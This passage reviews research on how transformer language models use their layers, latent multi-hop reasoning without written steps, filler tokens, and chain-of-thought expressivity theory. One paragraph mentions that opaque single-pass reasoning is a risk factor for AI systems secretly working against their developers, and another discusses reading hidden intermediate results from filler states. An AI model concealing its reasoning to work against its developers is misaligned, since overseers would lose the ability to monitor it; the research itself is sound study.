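More layers would be worth the delay if models used them to build longer chains of reasoning. Csordás and colleagues at Stanford University first compared 132 base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, on a public leaderboard. A regression predicted each model's score from its layer count, its width and the size of its feed-forward step. Layer count was highly significant (p < 0.0001), and remained so after controlling for model family. But the regression didn't include the amount or quality of the training data, and developers often train their deeper models on more text, so the result doesn't establish that the additional layers caused the better scores.

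They then ran tests inside trained models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the tests used ten grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The first test measured the length of each layer's update relative to the length of the running vector. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Growth of the running vector alone would make the ratio decline gradually, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop.

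The next test measured how much skipping each layer changed the updates of all later layers. It recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so a layer that mattered only occasionally would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The layers in the second half were still about as important for the final prediction as those in the first. They seem to add corrections to the prediction without building much on one another.

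Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. The architecture explains some of this, because what layer 70 computes for one token can reach later tokens only through layers 71 to 80. But the effect began to drop around layer 40, with half the layers still left to use the results.

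The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one at about the same point, near the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

If harder questions needed longer chains, they should draw more on the later layers. To test this, the researchers used a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. They calculated it for 20 competition maths problems at each difficulty level, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, a dataset whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

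A related test on arithmetic replaced a token's hidden state after a given layer with an uninformative average. All the tokens of the sum mattered equally until the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. If the model worked through the sum in order, the later terms would matter in later layers than the earlier ones.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deep model does anything that a shallower one can't. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. They take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation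 over more, smaller steps.

This is the weakest of their tests. As they acknowledge, it covers only one pair of models. Both models also start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions, so their layers would tend to line up by relative depth even if the larger model did extra computation in between.

Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, showed the same division into halves, and the smaller Qwen 3 models showed a weaker version of it. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers mostly seemed to work independently, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40. A single layer appeared to do most of this gathering, and after that point all the earlier results mattered.

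The fixed pattern may come from training on ordinary text. When Csordás and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was clearer when the models had to predict only the answers, not the questions, whose wording is largely unpredictable. On problems longer than any in the training data, a standard Transformer trained to predict only the answers scored 48%, compared with 41% for one that also learned to predict the questions. Training Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic only slightly changed how it used its layers.

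### Effective depth by size, training and difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They also defined three ways to put a number on effective depth, meaning the point where a model stops building up features and starts refining its prediction:

- the layer from which updates reinforce the running vector on average, after a stretch in which they partly cancel it
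- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the first layer where the overlap between the five likeliest tokens in the logit lens and in the final prediction exceeds 0.3

On grade-school maths problems, the base models reached these points at the following fractions of their total depth.

| Model | Layers | Updates start to reinforce | Distance halves | Top tokens overlap |
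|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant fraction of the layers as models grow, so larger models have more layers that do little except refine. The table partly supports this, but the fraction depends heavily on the measure. For the largest model, effective depth is 73% of the layers by the first measure and over 90% by the other two. The prediction is still changing substantially until quite near the top, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that half the layers are wasted. Hu and colleagues say that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable. For example, a 1.5B model's effective depth by the second measure was 7% on grade-school maths, 75% on an easier task and 89% on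 a harder one.

Hu and colleagues also compared the base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long written reasoning of its R1 model. These versions are much better at hard maths, but by these measures the 32B version did not use more of its layers on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school contest. The first measure was 73% for both the base and the reasoning-trained model. The other two were slightly lower after reasoning training, at 91% and 92% instead of 94% and 95%. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to longer written reasoning, not to more serial computation per token.

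Difficulty made little difference either. For the 32B base model, the first measure was 69% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, and 73% on both grade-school and contest maths. The other two measures were slightly lower for maths.

The difficulty comparisons in both studies have a weakness. The written solution to a hard problem usually has more steps than the solution to an easy one, but each step may be no harder, and a model only has to compute the next token. A model could therefore use the same depth per token on easy and hard problems and still be able to use more layers when a single token requires them. This is less of a problem for MQuAKE, because its answers are short names that leave no room for intermediate steps.

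### Mechanisms that span layers

Other research has found computations that clearly take several layers. One is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, when "Mrs" appears again in a text that contains "Mrs Dalloway", the model can predict "Dalloway". An attention head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Dalloway" is marked with "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to the token marked "Mrs" and raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. The second head uses the first head's output, so the mechanism takes at least two layers.

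Csordás and colleagues found traces of such mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B. Removing one layer's output from another layer's input, without letting the change spread further, had no effect on most pairs of layers but a strong effect on a few, some of them far apart in the stack. They don't dispute that models combine simple operations into more complex ones, but they say they know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of combination, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the answer itself and at other times passes its result to another mechanism.

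The Dallas experiment is close to an example. The model found Texas and used it to reach Austin, and finding Texas would have been the whole task if the prompt had asked for the state. But the experiment didn't test whether the model uses the same mechanism for both prompts.

These findings can both be right. An induction head or a two-step lookup fits easily in the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model, and the later layers can refine the result. A mechanism that needed more layers would conflict with evidence that late layers only refine, and maths is the least settled case. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which removing about half of a model's layers barely changed its score on a broad knowledge test but made it worse at maths, and other studies of skipped layers also found that maths was the exception. Some later layers may therefore contribute more to maths than the averages suggest.

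The two studies suggest that a model may use only some of its layers for a problem that needs a long chain of steps that depend on each other. If the second half of Llama 3.1 70B adds mostly independent corrections, the chain that carries intermediate results is closer to 40 layers than 80. This reflects how the model behaves after training on ordinary text, and the architecture still allows a chain of 80 layers.

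### Networks with a thousand layers

*DeepNet* (2022), by researchers at Microsoft, showed that Transformers with 1,000 layers can be trained using a modified form of post-norm. Before each addition, the model multiplies the running vector by a constant, about 6.7 for a 1,000-layer language model, and some weights start about ten times smaller than usual. Each update is then small compared with the vector it is added to, so rescaling the sum hardly shrinks the earlier contributions.

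A 200-layer DeepNet with 3.2 billion weights beat a 48-layer model with 12 billion by 5 BLEU points on a benchmark covering translation between many pairs of languages. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. The comparison favours depth, but different teams trained the two models on different data. Developers of large language models have not built models this deep, although DeepNet's results suggest that training instability alone does not prevent it.

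Depth has had a more striking effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Networks in this field usually have only two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) tested networks of up to 1,024 layers that control simulated bodies and robot arms. The agents receive no hand-designed rewards and instead learn to judge which actions lead towards a given goal by comparing states from their own past attempts.

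Deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better than shallow ones, depending on the task, and performance often jumped once the network passed a certain depth. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. With 256 layers, a humanoid in a maze learned to vault over a wall.

The result shows that extra depth can produce new abilities when the training task rewards them, an effect the Llama and Qwen studies did not find. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models. The networks were plain feed-forward stacks, and extra layers did little for several standard reinforcement learning methods. The networks were also only 256 units wide, so 1,000 layers need about 65 million weights. A Transformer with 1,000 layers and a width of 8,192 would have about 800 billion weights. Without a mixture of experts, every token would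 use all of them, nearly eight times as many as K3 uses per token.

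## What current models compute without writing steps down

The measurements on Llama and Qwen models suggest that a trained model builds on earlier results in only some of its layers. A more direct way to test how much a model can compute in one pass is to ask it questions that need intermediate results and have it answer without writing anything first.

### Chained facts

To complete the sentence "The author of *Beloved* was born in the city of", a model has to find the author, Toni Morrison, and then her birthplace, Lorain, Ohio. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and call the reasoning latent if the model writes none of it down. As with Texas and Austin in the Dallas prompt, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a higher layer.

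The order of the layers affects where a model needs to store its facts. Suppose the weights of layers 10 to 20 hold the fact that Morrison was born in Lorain. If the prompt contains Morrison's name, the vector that enters layer 10 already represents the author, and the model can retrieve the city. If the prompt contains only the title of the book and the model works out the author at layer 25, the layers that hold the birthplace have already run. The model then fails the combined question even though it can answer each half. To succeed, it needs another copy of the fact in a later layer.

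*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes studies from 2024 that found signs of this problem. Sohee Yang and colleagues used prompts about people such as the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They found that models internally identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but there was weaker evidence that the models then used this to find his mother. Biran and colleagues found that models identify the intermediate person or place in early layers and do the next lookup in later ones. They also copied hidden states from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another run through the layers in between. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In many of these failures, the model seems to have had the knowledge it needed but too few suitable layers left to use it.

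A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took two steps. Its training data may have included many articles that mention both *Beloved* and Lorain, so it could have learned to link them directly, which takes one lookup. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly with the United States by linking the actress to it or by guessing a frequent host. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine the facts in about 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year.

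*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control that trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no earlier text could contain the combination. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, such as a made-up person's favourite programming language with a real fact about that language. The storage problem is a plausible explanation. A real fact appears in many contexts during training, and some of them train the model to make it available in later layers. Brief fine-tuning on an isolated sentence trains the model to store the fact only where a direct question would need it.

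### Two, three and four hops

Newer models do better at combining facts they already know without writing steps down. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). Each question starts from a fact whose value is a whole number N, such as the atomic number of an element or the age at which a famous person died. The next hop might ask for the Nth state to join the union or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 + N. Another hop can ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

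One three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Few texts would mention both Pushkin and goldenrod, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between them. Greenblatt varied the answers enough that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

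Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain the much lower scores without written reasoning. In the table, "filler" means a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
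| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, possibly because it is a smaller model, as one reader suggested based on its price. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen by the same factor from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. The actual drop was steeper, which is consistent with running out of suitable layers, although the four-hop questions could also be harder in other ways.

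The Gemini scores are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning might have gone unreported. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%, partly because the model did so badly on four-hop questions.

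A model can look up facts in parallel when it only has to add them together. For example, the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died is 92 + 76 = 168, and neither lookup depends on the other. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao set up a prediction market on whether a language model could answer this question without written reasoning by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in 128 out of 128 attempts.

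Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. A model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum of two facts. When the model had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, the scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%.

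Models chain hops much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so that it could find each answer by matching text. With the question and tables repeated, it solved all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Attention can probably match text in many layers, whereas a fact from training is available only in the layers that store it. If so, how many facts a model can chain depends more on where it stores its knowledge than on how many layers it has.

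Accuracy also depends on how familiar the facts are. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions with filler rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to the model already knowing award winners unusually well.

### Competition problems answered at once

For maths, Greenblatt put together 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the others from Hungarian high-school contests. Better-known collections were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the answers. It solved 80–90% of their problems without any reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. On the new set, its success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder.

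Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, converted the scores into a time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. He estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 without written reasoning and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the best models would reach about nine minutes by December 2026.

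Greenblatt used Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME contest, rather than timing people. If the estimates were all too high by the same factor, the horizon would be too long by that factor but the doubling time would still be right. If they were further off for hard problems than for easy ones, the doubling time would be wrong too.

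The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of its serial depth. Opus 4.5 solved a problem that asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. A student may need a few minutes to see how to count the pairings. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. That takes two multiplications, and a model that has often seen the number of ways to pair up eight objects may need none.

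Greenblatt uses the ability to do maths without written reasoning as a rough measure of opaque reasoning, which is a risk factor for AI systems secretly working against their developers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to its assessment.

### What filler tokens can add

A count from 1 to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, although the count contains no information about the question. Filler tokens like these add hidden states but can't lengthen the chain of layer steps. In a 61-layer model, 300 extra tokens add 18,300 hidden states, in which the model can compute other things in parallel.

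Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) studied tasks where this extra room should help, such as deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. A list of 20 numbers has 190 pairs, so a model could use each of 190 filler tokens to add up one pair and check whether the list contains the number that would bring the total to zero. At the last token, it would then only have to check whether any pair had a match. The same few layers could handle a list of 2,000 numbers, but the model would need about two million filler tokens.

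London and Kanade proved that filler tokens, which they call pause tokens, let narrow Transformers with a fixed number of layers solve problems they otherwise can't. Without filler, a short input gives the model too few states to do all the parallel work that some fixed-depth circuits need. In their experiments, two-layer Transformers learned parity with filler tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them. Filler adds room for parallel work but no depth, so a Transformer with a fixed number of layers still can't solve problems outside TC0.

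Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use filler tokens, even when the model could use them. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with a row of periods and found that the periods didn't help. Pfau and colleagues got small Transformers to use dots, but only after training them on worked solutions that split into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found gains on a range of benchmarks when they included pause tokens throughout pretraining, and mixed results when they added them only in later training.

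### Gains in models from 2024 onwards

Later models use filler without any special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tests models on the 907 competition problems with no filler, with a count to 300 as filler, and with the question written out five times.

| Model | No filler | Count to 300 | Question five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
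| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

For Opus 4.5, a gain as large as its rise from 45% to 51% would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The gains at the bottom of the table are within the noise or close to it. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the earliest model to improve measurably, which it did with repeated questions, so the ability existed more than a year and a half before this test.

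Repeating the question may help for a reason that doesn't apply to a count. In the first copy, the mask keeps the states at early words from using anything that comes later, but in the second copy, the states at the same words can use the whole question. For models that benefit from repeats, the gain was roughly constant at about 0.4 of a doubling in time horizon, or three to four months of progress at the rate Greenblatt measured.

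Generated arithmetic showed larger gains. Each problem has five to seven operations, as in this one, where the division rounds down:

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) ÷ 30) × −68))

Five of the six operations in this problem have to happen in order. The chain starts with −35 × 23 = −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The other bracket is 133, so the answer is 133 − (−1,901) = 2,034. Opus 4.5 solved 46.8% of problems like this with no filler and 58.7% with a count to 100 as filler. Five sequential steps can fit in a modern model's forward pass if each takes few enough layers. The filler's extra positions might help with the work inside a step, such as computing the digits of a product, or hold partial results.

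More filler doesn't always help. When the filler was a count to 1,000, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the arithmetic fell back to 55.5%. A count to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although writing the question ten times raised it to 68.3%. Some of Gemini's drop may come from the test itself, because responses that include reasoning count as wrong and the model gives them more often under some prompts.

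### Whether the prompt only signals a harder question

Models are sensitive to wording, so the prompt might help simply by implying that the question is harder or the task more important, in which case the filler itself would have no effect. A reader of Greenblatt's post raised this possibility, and Greenblatt tested it by changing Opus 4.5's prompt.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No filler, no mention of it | 45.2% |
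| Filler, with an explanation that it gives extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| No filler, but the prompt promises it | 45.8% |

The score depended on whether the filler tokens were present, and hardly at all on what the prompt said about them. Their content also made little difference. A row of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text gave 51%.

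Brauer and colleagues found no gain on their tasks when they placed filler before the question instead of after it. If the filler tokens acted as a signal to try harder, they should help in either place. The model can use filler to compute on the question only when the filler comes after it, because the causal mask prevents the filler states from using later tokens.

Part of the benefit of repeating a question, though, may come from helping the model understand the task. With no worked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on the questions that add two facts, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. With ten worked examples and five repeats, it scored 85.7%. Repeating the question therefore seems to partly replace the examples, which usually help by showing a model what kind of answer is expected. Greenblatt has no explanation for this. His main tests of filler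 all include worked examples, so this effect should matter less there.

### Inside the filler tokens

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are open models, so Brauer and colleagues could look at their hidden states at the filler positions. They first confirmed that filler between the question and the answer, either dots or a count, helps both models.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
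| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter in the name of, for example, a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler helped DeepSeek V3 only a little on the two-fact task, partly because it also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The larger of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Scrambled counts and alphabets helped DeepSeek V3 about 10 points less than ordered ones, so filler can also interfere.

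Filler shifted the models' attention. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position directs up to 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler. With filler, that fell to 3–4%, and the filler positions received 13–18%. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other. Information therefore went from the question to the filler and from there to the answer.

Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every filler position. On sums of two facts, the value of one fact appeared at the first few filler tokens and the value of the other at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, the lens usually still showed both values but not the sum, so the errors came mostly from combining the facts rather than retrieving them.

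The logit lens shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the model on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th place to 11th among the model's candidate answers in the second run, and became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. On sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions that represented one of the facts had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 had much less effect. The filler states therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also computes the answer by other routes.

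This also bears on a disagreement about what models do with filler. Greenblatt describes their use of it as a basic form of metacognition, because nothing in the filler tells the model what to compute at each position. A reader suggested instead that the model may attempt the same problem at several positions and gain a little from the extra tries. Finding different facts at different positions suggests that the positions do somewhat different work, at least on sums. Greenblatt accepts that the effect could be something less interesting than the model choosing what to think about.

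The chain of equations is the closest of these tasks to a serial problem. In a shortened example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the question is 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order, because each number depends on the one before. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on this task, but the logit lens suggests that it did not add serial steps. Without filler, the earlier quantities appeared in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers, all at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each quantity appeared just before the token containing it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers one task.

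The models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when the instructions told it not to reason in words. On those attempts, 25 dots raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and 25 counting tokens raised it to 45.8%. Each of these tokens takes a separate pass, but a token that is always a dot gives the bottom layer no new information except that the count continues. The hidden results stay in the cache, where only higher layers can use them.

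Because intermediate results were visible in the hidden states, the researchers could recover them without knowing the answers. For each question, they collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions and asked another language model what the first model had been working on. The second model named the right values in 82–94% of cases. Without it, the values were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases. For sums of two facts, much of the improvement came from other words in the list, such as the names of elements. When the researchers kept only the numbers, the score on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. The method works for results that a single word or number can express, and Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with such results. A plan or an intention might be much harder to recover.

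### How this fits the depth limit

None of these results requires a chain longer than the number of layers. A three-hop question takes three lookups, and the chain of equations takes four arithmetic steps. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so it could use about 15 for each arithmetic step. The generated arithmetic has at most seven operations, and the answers can draw on thousands of hidden states at each layer.

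Many of the competition problems seem to need more steps than that, but the number of steps a person writes down only roughly indicates how many a model needs. A model may have memorized the result of several steps, as with the 105 pairings. It can try several approaches in parallel and keep the one that works, while a student would try them one at a time. It can also recognize that a problem resembles one in its training data and guess the likely answer. Each of these reduces the serial depth needed for a correct answer.

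The trend also suggests that depth hasn't been the main constraint on these tests. The time horizon Greenblatt measured doubled about every nine months, while published layer counts have barely changed since 2020. Developers of the top models in his tables don't publish layer counts, so some of the progress could have come from more layers. Better use of the same number of layers and more stored knowledge are more likely explanations, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on chained facts but better on maths.

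A model would clearly violate the limit if it solved chains of steps much longer than its stack of layers, on fresh random inputs, with no known way to shorten them. One possible test is to predict several thousand steps of Rule 110, a problem Liu and colleagues believe is inherently serial. But current models fail on chained facts at four hops, far below any limit set by the number of layers.

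## How written reasoning adds depth

Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly all of Ryan Greenblatt's chained-fact questions when it could reason in writing. Writing gives a model more forward passes, and each pass can use the results already written, starting at its lowest layer.

### One pass per rearrangement

Take the cup-tracking problem with the moves 42315, 12534 and 35142, starting from A B C D E. A model that reasons in writing can put down the order after each move:

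D B C A E, then D B A E C, then A C D E B

Each order depends only on the order before it and one instruction. Attention can fetch both, and a table of 14,400 entries gives the next order, so a few layers are enough for each move. The new order then becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass has all its layers available again. For 1,000 moves, the model writes 1,000 orders, which takes 1,000 passes if each order is one token, or 5,000 if each of the five letters is a separate token. The method uses only a few thousand of the layer steps available in these passes.

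In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe writing a token as resetting its depth to zero. They trained small Transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the partial results did far better, especially when they had few layers.

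A chain also gives a model more training targets, which could have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results while reading the moves, without writing them down. The models with a chain still did much better, so the extra passes mattered, not just the extra targets. The same was true of repeated squaring, where the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after division. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101, the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 97, 16. A model with a single layer could do this task once it could write each result.

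### What one token can carry

Each token carries only about 17 bits, which limits this method. The order of five cups takes 7 bits, so one token can record it. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so recording one takes at least 14 tokens.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) compares how much information tokens and vectors can carry. A set of m vectors carries up to m·d_eff·log₂B bits, where d_eff is the number of entries per vector that can vary independently and B is the number of values the model can tell apart in each. If 1,000 entries can each take 16 distinguishable values, one vector carries up to 4,000 bits, as much as about 240 tokens, though a model may not be able to use every combination. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) accordingly treats written reasoning as lossy compression.

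The small capacity also determines which methods work well in writing. Combining cup moves in pairs saves many steps inside a stack of layers but almost none in writing. For 1,000 moves, writing down the results of all the rounds would take 999 tokens, about as many as applying the moves one at a time would take.

### What longer chains make possible

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to t. Conversely, a program with memory proportional to t + log n can simulate a Transformer that writes t tokens, where n is the length of the prompt.

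| Tokens written | For a 1,000-token prompt | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| log₂n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| n | 1,000 | Every regular language, including the cups |
| n² | 1 million | Whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| Any polynomial in n | varies | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the problems a Transformer can solve with a logarithmic number of reasoning tokens lie in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues narrowed the class to TC0.

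The main difficulty in imitating a Turing machine is memory. The machine reads whatever it last wrote in the current cell of its tape, so the model must find the written token that records it. Attention can locate the cell from the machine's past moves, but it averages the moves instead of summing them, so cell 6 appears as 6/10 at token 10 and as 6/15 at token 15. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard length. The pairs (6/10, 1/10) and (6/15, 1/15) point in the same direction, so they become identical after rescaling, and attention can match them.

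The construction assumes that each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, that a token can't attend to itself, and that a layer can normalise part of a vector separately. The limits on what the models can do hold without these assumptions.

Li and colleagues use circuits instead of Turing machines. In their proof, each written token is the output of one logic gate, so T tokens can simulate a circuit with T gates, whatever its depth. For example, a circuit with inputs 0 and 1 might reverse the first input with a NOT gate, then combine the result with the second input in an AND gate. The model writes 1 for the NOT gate, then 1 for the AND gate. Each token's position encoding specifies which gate comes next and which earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward step applies the gate.

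Computing one gate per token uses little of what a large model can do in a single pass. Li and colleagues show that a model whose width grows polynomially, with logarithmic precision, can use T tokens to solve exactly the problems that take T + 1 operations, where a single operation can solve any problem in TC0.

Neither paper's constructions show that training would find these solutions. The circuit construction also stores the circuit's wiring in the position codes, so each input length needs its own model.

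### How short a chain can be

Proofs that a task needs a long chain are rarer, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves several for models in which each attention head reads only its top-scoring position. One concerns parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing down, after each bit, whether the count so far is odd or even. The paper proves that no chain these models use to solve parity can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

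The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them, which leaves each hidden state dependent on only a few of the remaining bits. Each written token then depends on only a few of them too. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits for every token determines the whole chain and the answer while many input bits are still free. The model therefore can't compute parity, because changing any one of the free bits would change the correct answer.

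The same method gives lower bounds for other tasks:

- Finding the median of N numbers takes a chain proportional to N, and listing the lower half in order is enough.
- Computing the middle digit of the product of two N-bit numbers takes at least on the order of N tokens. School multiplication takes about N², but a method based on the Fourier transform gets the whole product in about N·log N.
- Deciding whether one-way links lead from one point to another takes a chain proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. A search outward from the starting point achieves this, which is often much shorter than the n² tokens in the table above.

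In experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, ordinary Transformers succeeded when they wrote the running result after every bit, or even after only every second or third bit. They failed when the chains were much shorter than that.

These bounds apply to worst-case inputs, not typical ones, and they don't cover attention heads that average over many positions. Such heads can count, so in principle a fixed number of layers can compute parity without any chain of thought. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary Transformers can learn to solve these tasks with much shorter chains.

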